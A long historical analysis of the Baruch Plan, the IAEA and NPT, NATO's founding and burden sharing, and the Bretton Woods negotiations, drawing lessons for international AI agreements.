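Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the American plan, largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. Bringing in Republicans had worked well for the Charter, but Vandenberg had joined that delegation after its main text was settled. Baruch had the power to make policy. He refused to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's report, and Truman soon regretted appointing him.

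Baruch spoke to the commission on 14 June 1946. His speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), kept the Authority and the idea that any national activity in the dangerous fields would be a warning. He left more room for private business and let the Authority manage some dangerous activities without owning them. But his main changes concerned punishment and timing.

Baruch demanded that no state be able to use a veto to escape punishment for breaking the agreement. He reasoned that a government that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, which left too little time for debate. He also said the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of its stock and hand over its full know-how only once the control system was working and the penalties were in place.

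Zaidi and Dafoe also count an early survey of Soviet uranium among Baruch's changes. This is only partly right, because Acheson's committee already expected control to begin with raw materials. Baruch's real change to the sequence of steps was to put the main American concession last, whereas the consultants had left its date open.

Acheson, the columnist Walter Lippmann and the commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, all thought the veto was the wrong thing to fight over. If a great power broke the treaty, the others could respond, even by going to war, and a veto in the Security Council would not stop them. Abolishing the veto would not make them fight if they were unwilling to. The critics seem to have been right, and the demand hurt the plan's chances, since the Soviet Union had joined the UN on condition that it had a veto. Baruch had also pressed the point so hard in public that he could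 hardly drop it.

### Gromyko's proposal

Andrei Gromyko replied for the Soviet Union five days later. *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a press account of the time, reported that he proposed a treaty under which states would renounce atomic weapons, destroy their stocks within three months of the treaty taking effect, and pass laws within six months to punish violations. In July he told a private meeting that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*. He added that the Security Council could impose sanctions on violators, but the veto would still have applied.

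The Soviet position moved somewhat that autumn. In October, Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a physicist advising the delegation, warned Moscow that the Soviet Union appeared to oppose verification altogether. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's files, reports that on 9 November he approved a proposal for permanent international control and special inspection bodies, both within the Security Council system.

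| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the dangerous plants | An international authority | An international authority, as owner or manager | National governments |
| When the American bombs go | No date set | After controls and penalties are working | Within three months of entry into force |
| How others detect cheating | Any national activity in the dangerous fields is illegal | The same | Little at first; inspection bodies from November 1946 |
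| Veto over punishment | Not settled | No | Yes |

### Who gives up what first

The United States had fewer than 20 bombs even in 1947, but it had the plants and knowledge to make more. The Soviet Union had no bomb, but the Americans did not know how far its research had advanced or how much uranium it had. Wallace compared the negotiation to a card game in which these two gaps in American knowledge were the only cards the Soviets held. Baruch was asking them to show both cards before the Americans decided whether to go on playing.

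If the two governments had followed the sequence the Americans proposed, the Authority would have surveyed Soviet uranium, and its staff would have learned where the mines were and probably a good deal about the plants. If the United States had then found fault with the arrangements and withdrawn, it would still have had its bombs and would have known which Soviet sites to target. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto.

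The Soviet sequence would have required the United States to destroy its bombs within three months, before anyone had established what the Soviet Union was building. A secret Soviet programme could have continued. The Soviet army would also have remained the strongest in Europe, and American planners were counting on the bomb to offset it after the United States had sent most of its troops home.

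The American order would also have been harder to reverse for the side that moved first. The Soviet Union could not have made its mines secret again, whereas the United States could have rebuilt its bombs, since Gromyko's treaty would not have taken away its plants or scientists. That would have been little comfort to Washington during the months of rebuilding. Even discussing the plan carried a risk, because Acheson's committee estimated that the facts other governments needed to judge it might save a capable rival up to a year of a five-year bomb programme.

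The usual remedy is to break a bargain into small steps that both sides take together, so that neither risks much at once. But nobody could say how many bombs the United States should give up in exchange for a map of Soviet uranium. Reordering the steps also would not have solved the problem that Zaidi and Dafoe consider fundamental, which is that any inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have given them a list of targets.

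### The vote of December 1946 and the veto of June 1948

The commission's vote on the American plan and a Soviet veto were eighteen months apart, though some accounts treat them as one event. On 30 December 1946 the Atomic Energy Commission adopted its first report by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), cabled these figures home that evening, and Kihss (1946) gave the same ones in a press report from the meeting. The vote took place in the commission, where no member had a veto, although Zaidi and Dafoe place it in the Security Council and describe the abstentions as an effective veto. The report, which included Baruch's clause against vetoing punishment, went to the Council the next day.

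Gromyko had objected that the report did not place the control system clearly under the Council, that its veto clause amounted to rewriting the Charter, and that a ban on atomic weapons should come first. The Australians complained that he was throwing away six months of work.

The Council took up the report early in 1947 and in March asked the commission for another. In June the Soviet Union offered periodic inspection of plants that would stay in national hands, the arrangement that Lilienthal's group had rejected the year before. The commission's majority rejected it too. In May 1948 the commission reported that it had reached an impasse and recommended suspending its work.

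Dmitry Manuilsky of Soviet Ukraine argued in the Security Council on 22 June 1948 that atomic weapons should be banned before controls were set up (UN Security Council, *Three Hundred and Twenty-Fifth Meeting*, 1948). If Chicago decided to stop the slaughter of cattle, he said, it would ban slaughter and enforce the ban, and only butchers trying to get round it would insist on first controlling the ore that goes into their knives. He also pointed out that nobody had demanded control of the whole chemical industry before banning chemical warfare. The butcher comparison fails because a knife is a small part of a slaughterhouse, while a plutonium plant is most of a bomb programme, so a ban on only the finished weapon would leave a government free to do nearly all the work of building one.

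That day the Soviet Union did use its veto, blocking an American resolution that endorsed the commission's reports. Nine members voted for the resolution, and the Soviet Union and Ukraine voted against it. The Council then sent the reports to the General Assembly, which endorsed the majority's plan in November by 40 votes to 6, but the Assembly's vote was not binding. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and the UN dissolved the commission in 1952.

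### Was agreement ever possible?

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had so many causes that removing one or two would not have changed the result. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and he firmly opposed foreign inspectors. By mid-1946 the Truman administration had also lost whatever hope it had of an agreement, and was negotiating mainly for propaganda.

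Many American officials also saw little need to make concessions to get an agreement, because they expected their monopoly to last. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, was still comparing Soviet industry to an oxcart in 1948. Two senior science officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within about four years, and the first Soviet test came four years after the first American one.

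Historians who have studied the Soviet side, such as David Holloway, Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko, mostly doubt that Stalin would have accepted any form of control. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. Others see a missed chance. *American Prometheus* (2005), Kai Bird and Martin Sherwin's biography of Oppenheimer, argues that abandoning the Acheson-Lilienthal approach lost an early opportunity for a good-faith effort to prevent the arms race. Sherwin has also written about the physicist Niels Bohr, who advised Roosevelt in 1944 to tell Stalin about the bomb and open talks. Vladislav Zubok has speculated that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating.

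The pessimists have the better evidence. Stalin's crash programme began before the United States had made any proposal, so Baruch's terms cannot have caused it. Bird and Sherwin's claim is also narrower than it first appears, since a good-faith effort could still have failed. But Gromyko added that Stalin knew Truman would not give up atomic weapons, and no American offer tested this belief by setting a date for giving them up. A better offer would probably have failed in 1946. No one knows whether an approach in 1944 would have done better, and the Soviet records are thin.

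*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Most of those that discuss the Baruch Plan treat it as a warning. One, by Boudreaux and colleagues, concludes that the Soviet Union saw the plan as a way to lock in American dominance, and that rivals will not accept an AI agreement that locks in one country's dominance.

### The IAEA and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

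Governments later settled for much less. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes peaceful nuclear energy and inspects nuclear sites to check that states are not using them for weapons, but it does not run the world's mines or reactors. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) explains that the agency's 35-member board can refer a state found in violation to the Security Council, but the agency cannot punish anyone itself. Its founders had accepted dangerous plants in national hands and a veto over punishment, the two things Baruch most wanted to avoid.

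The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970. It allows the five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 to keep their weapons, in return for a promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members give up nuclear weapons, accept IAEA inspection and get access to civilian nuclear technology. The treaty avoided the dispute of 1946 because it did not require any nuclear power to disarm first or by a set date. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues think the treaty became possible only once the two superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to keep the number of nuclear states small.

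The Non-Proliferation Treaty has done fairly well at limiting the number of countries with nuclear weapons. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have them in the 1970s, and today nine do. Alliances and the cost of a bomb programme are part of the reason the number has stayed low. Of the nine, India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

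Inspection has had the trouble Lilienthal's group predicted. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme alongside the sites inspectors were visiting, and the inspectors learned its extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. Wasil and colleagues recount that an opposition group, rather than the IAEA, exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002. Iran replied that its enrichment was peaceful. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not forbid members to enrich uranium, so governments have argued ever since about what Iran intended. The 1946 plan would have made a national enrichment plant illegal whatever its purpose.

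## NATO: a defence promise within a limited group

By early 1948 the Security Council was deadlocked, and the governments of western Europe no longer expected it to protect them from the Soviet Union. Article 51 of the Charter let them promise to defend one another without the Council's permission, and they could leave out any government that was unlikely to agree. NATO's founders therefore began by giving up the goal, shared by the UN's planners and Baruch, of a system that included the Soviet Union.

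### From Brussels to the Pentagon

Communists seized power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and Norway feared it would be the next country to come under Soviet pressure. On 17 March, Britain, France, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed the Brussels Treaty. In the text NATO publishes, they promised that if one of them was attacked in Europe, the others would give it "all the military and other aid and assistance in their power". They had little aid to give, and the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of the North Atlantic Treaty and Subsequent Accessions* treats the pact mainly as a signal to Washington that Europeans would organise their own defence if Americans backed it.

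Five days later, American, British and Canadian officials began secret talks in the Pentagon. The Americans kept France out as a security risk, but one of the British diplomats taking notes, Donald Maclean, was a Soviet spy. The officials considered a worldwide pact of free nations but rejected it as too cumbersome and slow. They chose the North Atlantic as the boundary partly to stop Latin American states and Australia from asking to join. By 1 April they had a paper that outlined much of the later treaty. They presented it as a purely American document, and the talks stayed secret until 1974.

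The secrecy helped the Truman administration with the Senate, because it let senators believe the idea was partly theirs. The State Department asked Arthur Vandenberg, who now chaired the foreign relations committee, to draft a resolution, and the Senate passed it on 11 June. *Senate Resolution 239* supported regional arrangements for self-defence. It also called, without result, for removing the veto from the peaceful settlement of disputes, a change the United States had helped to defeat when Evatt proposed it in San Francisco. Less than two weeks after the vote, the Soviet Union blockaded Berlin, and formal negotiations began in July.

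*The American Origins of NATO* (Foot, 1984) argues that the Soviet threat was necessary to the American decision but does not fully explain it. Germany was another reason. In February 1949 the secretary of state, Dean Acheson, told senators that without a pact of this kind France might never accept a looser occupation of Germany, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1949).

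The United States, Canada and the five Brussels Treaty countries wrote nearly all of the text. The State Department's *Report of the International Working Group to the Ambassadors’ Committee* (1948) shows that they planned to invite other countries when the wording was fairly definite but not yet final, so that none would face a "take it or leave it" offer. Norway, Denmark, Iceland, Portugal and Italy joined in time to sign. Portugal was a dictatorship, but it owned the Azores, which the military planners wanted. Ireland declined because Britain still held Northern Ireland, and Sweden stayed neutral.

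### What the treaty promises

*The North Atlantic Treaty* (1949) has only fourteen articles. Article 3 commits the members to build up their ability to resist attack through "self-help and mutual aid". It doesn't say how much they must spend, and the allies have argued about that since. Article 4 requires the allies to consult whenever any of them believes it is under threat, even if nobody has attacked. Poland invoked Article 4 in September 2025 after Russian drones entered its airspace.

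Under Article 5, the allies promise to treat an attack on one as an attack on all, and each must help the ally attacked. The wording on what kind of help became weaker between the Brussels Treaty and the final text.

| Text | What each member must do after an attack |
|---|---|
| Brussels Treaty, March 1948 | Give "all the military and other aid and assistance in their power" |
| Draft of December 1948 | Take "such military or other action" as "may be necessary" |
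| North Atlantic Treaty, April 1949 | Take "such action as it deems necessary, including the use of armed force" |

The December draft did not specify who would decide what was necessary. The final text leaves that decision to each ally. An ally that sends nothing would break the treaty, but one that sends supplies instead of soldiers could argue that it had met its obligation.

American senators insisted on this because under the US Constitution only Congress can declare war, and they did not want a treaty to make that decision in advance. Another State Department *Memorandum of Conversation* (1949) records that Vandenberg objected to the words "forthwith", "military" and "as may be necessary" at a meeting on 5 February 1949. Nine days later Tom Connally, who had succeeded Vandenberg as chairman, suggested adding "as it may deem necessary". He even questioned whether the treaty should call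 an attack on one an attack on all, and preferred "a threat to the peace of all". Acheson noted in *Memorandum of Conversation with the President* (1949) that Truman wanted to keep the phrase about armed force and would give it up only after "a stout fight". The treaty kept that phrase and "forthwith", as the Europeans wanted, but let each member choose its response.

Article 11 adds that each state will carry out the treaty through its own "constitutional processes". In substance, the drafters wrote Lodge's 1920 reservation to the League Covenant into the treaty. Lodge's grandson and namesake, also a Republican senator from Massachusetts, helped lead the campaign to ratify it.

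Acheson told the committee that the United States would not automatically be at war if someone attacked an ally. When one senator asked whether the country would have to send substantial numbers of troops to Europe more or less permanently, Acheson answered with "a clear and absolute 'No'". But Time reported that he admitted Article 3 would make senators who ratified the treaty vote "less freely" on military aid afterwards.

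The Senate approved the treaty on 21 July 1949 by 82 votes to 13, after rejecting three reservations. One stated that Article 5 did not oblige Congress to declare war. Most senators agreed with it, but it lost by 87 to 8 because the treaty already imposed no such obligation and Acheson had asked them to add nothing. The wording that satisfied the Senate left the allies with a promise that might mean very little in a crisis, so they have spent much of the time since then trying to make it believable by other means.

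Since 1969, twenty years after the treaty took effect, Article 13 has allowed any member to leave by giving the US government a year's notice. No member has left. The negotiators also discussed a clause for expelling a member, but found it hard to word and dropped it.

### Deciding by consensus

The treaty creates a council of all members but sets no voting rule for it, except that inviting a new member requires unanimity. In practice the allies decide everything by consensus, so Luxembourg has the same formal power to block a decision as the United States.

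Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) reports that small organisations and security organisations are the most likely to use unanimity. States join such bodies more readily because nobody can outvote them, and they tend to comply with decisions they have accepted, but requiring unanimity makes decisions slow. The note is an informal review that relies partly on conversations with language models, though NATO's record fits its findings. Turkey and Hungary held up Sweden's application for nearly two years before it joined in March 2024.

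A veto in NATO still does much less damage than one in the Security Council. An ally can stop NATO from acting as an organisation, but it cannot stop the other allies from helping a victim, because Article 5 binds each of them separately and Article 51 of the UN Charter permits them to act.

### How Korea produced an army

The North Atlantic Council's *Final Communiqué* (1949), from its first session that September, set up a defence committee, a military committee and five regional planning groups. The alliance had no commander and no forces of its own.

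North Korea invaded the South in June 1950. Many in western Europe feared that Germany, also divided, would be next. In September the allies agreed to form a joint force, in December they chose General Dwight Eisenhower to command it, and in April 1951 his headquarters near Paris began work. The change took about nine months and required no new treaty.

Truman also decided to send four more divisions to Europe, although Acheson had told the Senate that the US would not do this. After three months of debate, the Senate backed the decision by 69 votes to 21, according to a list published by the US Congress. It added a non-binding opinion that Congress should approve any future policy of sending troops abroad under Article 3. The number of American troops in Europe peaked at more than 400,000 in the 1950s. Greece and Turkey joined NATO in 1952, and West Germany joined in 1955.

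These troops did more than Article 5 to make the American promise credible, because a Soviet attack would have killed Americans in its first hours. A president could hardly have decided then that no action was necessary. This history is somewhat encouraging for anyone planning an AI agreement. The treaty was vague, but it gave governments a council and a habit of consulting, which they could build on quickly when a shock came. Without that shock, they might not have gone beyond setting up committees.

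### Sharing nuclear weapons without giving them away

In 1952 the allies set a target of 96 divisions, which they never came near. They relied on American nuclear weapons instead, but the McMahon Act of 1946 forbade the United States to share these weapons, or information about them, with any other country. The ban applied even to Britain and Canada, which had helped to build the bomb. Roosevelt and Churchill had secretly agreed to go on working together, and Senator Brien McMahon later said he had not known this when he wrote the bill.

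The ban did not stop Britain from testing a bomb in 1952. In 1958 Congress changed the law so that the United States could share weapon designs with allies that had already made substantial progress of their own. In practice that meant Britain, which qualified because it had gone ahead alone. France received no such help and tested its own bomb in 1960.

The United States stationed nuclear weapons on other allies' territory from 1954, and had about 7,000 in Europe by the early 1970s. American soldiers kept custody of the warheads, and allied aircraft or missiles would deliver them in wartime. Custody was sometimes nominal. In 1960 a group from Congress visited bases in Europe and found allied fighters on alert with American bombs already attached, guarded by a single American sentry with a rifle. The visit led the United States to adopt electronic locks that prevented anyone without an American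 code from arming the weapons.

West Germany had promised not to make nuclear weapons, and American officials worried that it would want more say over its allies' weapons. They proposed a Multilateral Force. By 1963 the plan was for 25 ships carrying 200 missiles, with crews drawn from several countries. A destroyer sailed with a mixed crew for over a year to show that the arrangement could work. But the allies would have paid for a fleet whose missiles they could not fire without American consent. France opposed the plan, Britain disliked it, and the Soviet Union said it would give West Germany access to nuclear weapons. President Johnson let the plan lapse at the end of 1964.

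The allies settled on a much more modest arrangement, the Nuclear Planning Group, which first met in 1967. Defence ministers meet there to discuss where the weapons are, what they are for and how NATO might use them. All NATO members except France now belong. The group gives the allies information and a voice in planning, but the American president still decides whether to release American weapons. It also helped make the Non-Proliferation Treaty possible, because the Soviet Union could tolerate consultation more easily than a shared fleet.

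Most of these governments wanted some assurance that the Americans would neither abandon them nor start a nuclear war on their soil without asking them first. Consultation met much of that need. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a frontier AI project run by the United States with its allies. Such a project would raise the same question of how much control to share.

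### Keeping technology from the other side

The allies also worked together to deny technology to the Soviet bloc. The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or COCOM, began work in Paris in January 1950. Its members were the NATO allies except Iceland, joined by Japan and much later Australia, but it was never part of NATO. COCOM had no treaty, and for years governments barely acknowledged that it existed. Members agreed on lists of weapons, nuclear items and industrial goods with military uses, and each enforced the lists through its own laws. A member that wanted to sell a restricted item needed the consent of all the others.

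The arrangement at first depended on American aid. Under the Battle Act of 1951, the United States threatened to cut off aid to countries that sold strategic goods to the Soviet bloc. The threat lost force as Europe recovered, and Britain led a push that shortened the lists considerably in 1954 and 1958. European firms also suspected the Americans of using the rules to hold back competitors.

Enforcement was only as good as the weakest national authority. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a Japanese firm, and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state company, supplied the Soviet Union with computer-controlled machines for milling submarine propellers. Toshiba Machine had described the machines in its export papers as a simpler model. When the sale became public in 1987, American officials said it had helped make Soviet submarines much quieter. Others pointed out that the submarines had begun to get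 quieter before the machines arrived.

It is hard to say how much COCOM slowed Soviet technology, because the Soviet economic system also held it back. COCOM lasted an impressive 44 years on an informal agreement. It closed in 1994, when its members no longer had a common enemy. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, includes Russia and lets each member decide its own exports, so no member can veto another's sale.

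### Who pays

Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser explained in *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966) why the largest member of an alliance tends to pay more than its share. An alliance that deters an attack protects all its members, including those that spent little, so each member has a reason to let others pay.

In a simple model of two allies, each ally's net benefit is the value it places on security minus its own spending. That value is *a* times the natural logarithm of the two allies' total spending, so each extra unit of spending adds less security than the one before. The large ally has *a* = 10 and the small one has *a* = 4.

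When total spending is T, one more unit is worth about *a*/T to an ally and costs it 1, so it stops spending when T reaches *a*. The large ally wants a total of 10 and the small one wants 4. Once the large ally has spent 10, the small one already has more defence than it would have bought, so it spends nothing. If the small ally spent 2, the large one would cut its spending to 8 and the total would still be 10. Acting together, they would count the benefit to both, (10 + 4)/T for one more unit, and would spend 14.

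| | Large ally spends | Small ally spends | Large ally's net benefit | Small ally's net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alliance | 10 | 4 | 13.0 | 1.5 |
| Alliance, each choosing for itself | 10 | 0 | 13.0 | 9.2 |
| Joint optimum, small ally pays 1 | 13 | 1 | 13.4 | 9.6 |
| Joint optimum, small ally pays 4 | 10 | 4 | 16.4 | 6.6 |

The small ally will agree to move to the joint optimum only if it pays less than about 1.3, even though it has 4/14 of the total interest in security. If asked to pay 4, it would do better to keep free-riding. If the large ally threatened to abandon it, however, the small ally would pay up to about 9 to keep the alliance, because its net benefit on its own would be only 1.5. But the threat works only if the large ally can withhold protection, and the model assumes that it cannot. American presidents who cast doubt on Article 5 are, in effect, trying to make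 that assumption false.

Olson and Zeckhauser found that in 1964 the larger NATO economies tended to spend a larger share of their income on defence. Later studies, notably by Todd Sandler and co-authors, found that this pattern weakened after the late 1960s. They argued that much military spending mainly benefits the country that pays for it, for example by defending its coast or fighting its colonial wars, so allies cannot free-ride on it.

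Recent figures show milder free-riding than the model predicts. In 2025 the United States accounted for 52% of the allies' combined GDP and 60% of their defence spending, according to Airforce Technology (2026). Some of that US spending goes to forces in Asia, which makes the imbalance look larger than it is.

The allies have tried to fix the problem with a spending target, but it achieved little on its own. Defence ministers agreed on 2% of GDP in 2006, and leaders repeated it in 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea. CSIS's *What Does NATO Defense Spending Look Like Heading into the Ankara Summit?* (2026) counts three members at that level in 2014 and only seven in 2022. After Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine that year, the European allies and Canada increased their spending by 54% in real terms in three years.

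At The Hague in 2025, the allies promised to spend 5% of GDP by 2035, with 3.5% for core defence and 1.5% for related spending, such as on protecting infrastructure. They will review the target in 2029, according to NATO. Spain negotiated an exemption. *Defence Spending* (2026), from the Estonian research centre ICDS, gives the latest estimates in 2021 prices. The European allies and Canada will spend about $634 billion in 2026, or 2.53% of their GDP, and the United States about $850 billion. Their share of the total, excluding the United States, has risen from 30.3% in 2021 to 42.7%. Slovenia is the only member still below 2%.

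Lithuania spends the most relative to income, at 5.33%, followed by Estonia at 5.11%, Latvia at 4.92% and Poland at 4.68%. The simple model predicts that countries as small as the Baltic states would spend nothing, but fear of attack now explains differences in defence spending better than size does. All four countries border Russia or its ally Belarus, and they evidently do not consider American protection certain enough to rely on.

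### Do alliances deter attack?

No state has launched a full-scale invasion of a NATO member's European or North American territory since 1949. This is weak evidence that NATO's defence promise deters attack, because the Soviet Union may never have intended to invade. Political scientists have therefore compared many alliances over two centuries.

In a 2003 paper, Brett Ashley Leeds studied disputes between 1816 and 1944 and separated alliances by what their members promised, which earlier researchers had often failed to do. States were less likely to start a military dispute with a country whose allies had promised to defend it. They were more likely to start one if their own allies had promised to join an attack or stay neutral. In 2011 Jesse Johnson and Leeds extended the period to 2001 and found the same protective effect. They also found that defence pacts did not make their members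 more likely to start disputes. A common worry is that a guarantee will encourage a reckless government to do so.

In 2015, Michael Kenwick, John Vasquez and Matthew Powers challenged the claim that alliances deter conflict. They compared the years just before and just after states formed an alliance and found no general fall in disputes. Before the nuclear age, conflict tended to increase after states formed alliances. Vasquez had long argued that alliances alarm rivals, who then arm and form alliances of their own.

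Leeds and Johnson replied that governments often form alliances because they already expect trouble, so a rise in disputes soon afterwards might have been larger without the alliance. The reply is persuasive about the years around an alliance's founding, but their own results have a similar weakness, since states choose their allies and may prefer partners that nobody was likely to attack. On balance, the evidence suggests that clearly defensive pacts have some deterrent effect, but it is less conclusive than NATO's supporters and critics usually claim. It is a weak guide to NATO in particular, because few alliances have had a joint command or nuclear weapons.

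Leeds, Andrew Long and Sara Mitchell calculated in 2000 that allies kept their promises about three quarters of the time in wars between 1816 and 1944. A later study covering more recent wars found that they did so about half the time. Both figures probably understate how reliable allies are, because attackers tend to choose victims whose allies look unlikely to help. NATO has invoked Article 5 once, on behalf of the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

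### The alliance in 2026

All of NATO's founders are still among its 32 members. At their July summit in Ankara, the members' leaders affirmed an "ironclad commitment" to Article 5 (NATO, 2026). Doubts about that commitment concern the United States. Before the summit, Trump complained about European spending and the allies' refusal to help in his war with Iran, and again threatened to take control of Greenland, which belongs to Denmark. ICDS (2026) reports that he spoke of "love" and "unity" at the end but avoided answering a direct question afterwards.

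The treaty did not oblige the allies to help against Iran, because Article 5 covers attacks on members in Europe and North America, and the United States and Israel were fighting a war in the Middle East. Trump nevertheless accused the allies in March of doing "absolutely nothing", according to Al-Monitor (2026). The Greenland threat raised a problem that the treaty hardly addresses. Its drafters thought serious disputes between members were too unlikely to need special procedures, and an alliance that depends on one member's army cannot easily defend itself against that member. According to a September headline in YAC News' *Pentagon weighs withdrawing up to 40,000 US troops from Europe* (2026), the United States had settled for military access it largely already had.

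In June the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, began a review of American forces in Europe and said American dues to NATO would depend on whether others met their spending targets. CSIS puts NATO's common funds at about €4.6 billion in 2025, of which the United States pays about 15%, so withholding dues would matter far less than withdrawing troops. European governments had feared losing 25,000 of the roughly 80,000 American troops stationed there, but by November they expected to lose about 5,000, mostly from Germany, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon eyes smaller troop cuts across Europe in reversal* (2026). Reasons included higher European spending and the Iran war, which had reminded the Pentagon how much it uses its European bases. Trump may not decide until late December or early 2027, according to the Ukrainian news site h.ua.

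Higher defence spending has not always brought more protection. *Quiet U.S. pullback in Eastern Europe sparks wider allied worries* (Apps, 2026) describes how the United States withdrew several hundred troops from Estonia without saying when they might return, although Estonia had already passed the 5% target.

A 2023 law bars a president from withdrawing from the treaty without the consent of two thirds of the Senate or a new act of Congress. A 2025 law bars the Pentagon from cutting its forces in Europe below 76,000 troops unless it first consults allies and analyses the risks. A cut of 5,000 would bring the total to about that level. But neither law can make a president fight, and under the wording that Connally and Vandenberg obtained in 1949, a president who did not want to defend Estonia could stay in NATO and decide that very little action was necessary.

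## Bretton Woods: the IMF, the World Bank and the failed trade organisation

NATO's founders left each ally to decide what its promise required. The governments that founded the IMF five years earlier tried to settle nearly everything in advance, down to the number of hours the Fund could take to answer certain requests. Most of these rules came into use more than ten years late, and the central one, fixed exchange rates, broke down in 1971. The IMF survived and now has 191 members. The trade organisation governments planned alongside the IMF never opened, but a temporary agreement took its place for 47 years.

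The planners wanted to prevent a repeat of the 1930s, when many governments restricted payments abroad and devalued their currencies (lowered their price in gold or other currencies) to make exports cheaper. American officials believed that these policies had deepened the Depression and helped to bring on the war, but they may have misread what happened. Edwin Truman (2017), in *The End of the Bretton Woods International Monetary System*, cites the economic historian Douglas Irwin, who argues that governments usually tried trade barriers first and devalued only when those failed. Countries that resisted devaluation longest, such as France, tended to put up more barriers. If Irwin is right, fixing exchange rates more firmly was a poor way to free trade.

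### Keynes's clearing union and White's fund

A country that pays foreigners more than it receives from them has a balance-of-payments deficit, and eventually it runs short of gold and foreign currency. It then has to cut spending, devalue or block imports. A country with a surplus can keep collecting gold, so the deficit countries have to do the adjusting unless some rule makes surplus countries share it. In 1941 John Maynard Keynes at the British Treasury and Harry Dexter White at the US Treasury independently began drafting such rules.

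*Proposals for an International Clearing Union* (Keynes, 1942) described a bank for central banks that would start with no money. If Britain bought more from the rest of the world than it sold, the union would debit Britain and credit surplus countries in a new unit called bancor. Debits and credits would always match, and no country could withdraw its credit in gold, so the union could not run out of money. Each country could overdraw up to a quota based on its pre-war trade.

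Keynes's plan was less even-handed between debtors and creditors than its reputation suggests. Both would pay 1% a year on the part of their average balance above a quarter of their quota, and another 1% on the part above half. A country with a quota of $400 million and a balance of $300 million would therefore pay $3 million, whether it was in debt or in credit. But the union could make a country devalue before letting its debt rise above half its quota. A country whose credit stayed above half its quota had to discuss remedies, such as cutting tariffs or raising the value of its currency, but made the final decision itself.

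White proposed a fund into which members would pay gold and their own currencies. A country in deficit would use its own currency to buy foreign currency from the fund. Riddle's *British and American Plans for International Currency Stabilization* (1943) compared the versions of their plans that the two governments published that year.

| | Keynes's clearing union | White's fund |
|---|---|---|
| Where the money comes from | Overdrafts that the union creates | Gold and currencies that members pay in |
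| Total quotas | About $30 billion | At least $5 billion |
| Most the United States could have to provide | Nearly $26 billion | Its own quota, for example $2 billion |
| Votes | British Empire 35%, United States 14% | No country above 20% |

Keynes and White each protected his own country's position. Britain expected large deficits after the war, and Keynes wanted to give it time to recover without causing unemployment at home. The United States expected surpluses, and White wanted to limit how many dollars it would have to lend while opening foreign markets to American exporters. The Americans objected to the credit that other countries could draw automatically, more than to the charges on surpluses, which were small. Even if the United States had reached the $26 billion limit, it would have paid about $490 million a year, or less than 2% of its balance.

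The British answered that $26 billion was unrealistic because it assumed every other country would borrow to its limit and the United States would do nothing to reduce its surplus. This was fair, but White's team was thinking about Congress, which was unlikely to approve an open-ended commitment. White had in mind an American quota small enough for the Treasury to pay from a fund it already held, without a new appropriation.

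### Why the American plan won

By September 1943 the British had given up on the clearing union and were trying to amend White's plan. They had little choice, because they depended on American aid under the Lend-Lease Act, had promised in return to stop discriminating against American trade, and knew they would need another loan after the war. The two governments published a joint statement in April 1944, three months before the conference.

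The best inside account is *The Bretton Woods Debates* (1994) by Raymond Mikesell, an economist on White's staff. It describes the conference of 44 delegations as a drafting meeting with "a facade of democratic procedure". American officials ran the secretariat and kept out proposals that contradicted the joint statement. Most of the other industrial countries had only governments in exile. Keynes had little reason to object, since he had hoped that Britain and the United States would write the charter without the "confused counsels of an international conference".

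The delegates did fight over quotas, because a member's quota set its payment to the Fund, its borrowing limit and most of its votes. White had told Mikesell in 1943 to find a formula that gave the United States about $2.9 billion, Britain half as much, the Soviet Union slightly less than Britain, and China less again. Mikesell spent four days trying dozens of combinations and arrived at this:

quota = (0.02*Y* + 0.05*R* + 0.10*M* + 0.10*V*) × (1 + *X*/*Y*)

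*Y* is national income, *R* is reserves of gold and dollars, *M* is average imports, *V* is the largest variation in exports, and *X* is average exports. Suppose a country had an income of $10 billion, reserves, imports and exports of $1 billion each, and an export variation of $500 million. The first bracket comes to $400 million and the second to 1.1, so its quota would be $440 million.

Roosevelt had promised the Chinese that they would rank above France, but no version of the formula produced that result. Under the formula, France should have had at least $700 million and China $350 million. The Americans changed the numbers, giving France $450 million and China $550 million. White forbade Mikesell to reveal the formula, so Mikesell gave the quota committee a rambling twenty-minute talk about its scientific basis. Pierre Mendès France, who led the French delegation, later confronted him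 in a rage in the hotel lobby. Mikesell thought afterwards that three separate quotas, for payments, borrowing and votes, would have been more logical. Separate quotas would also have let members argue about power openly instead of through statistics.

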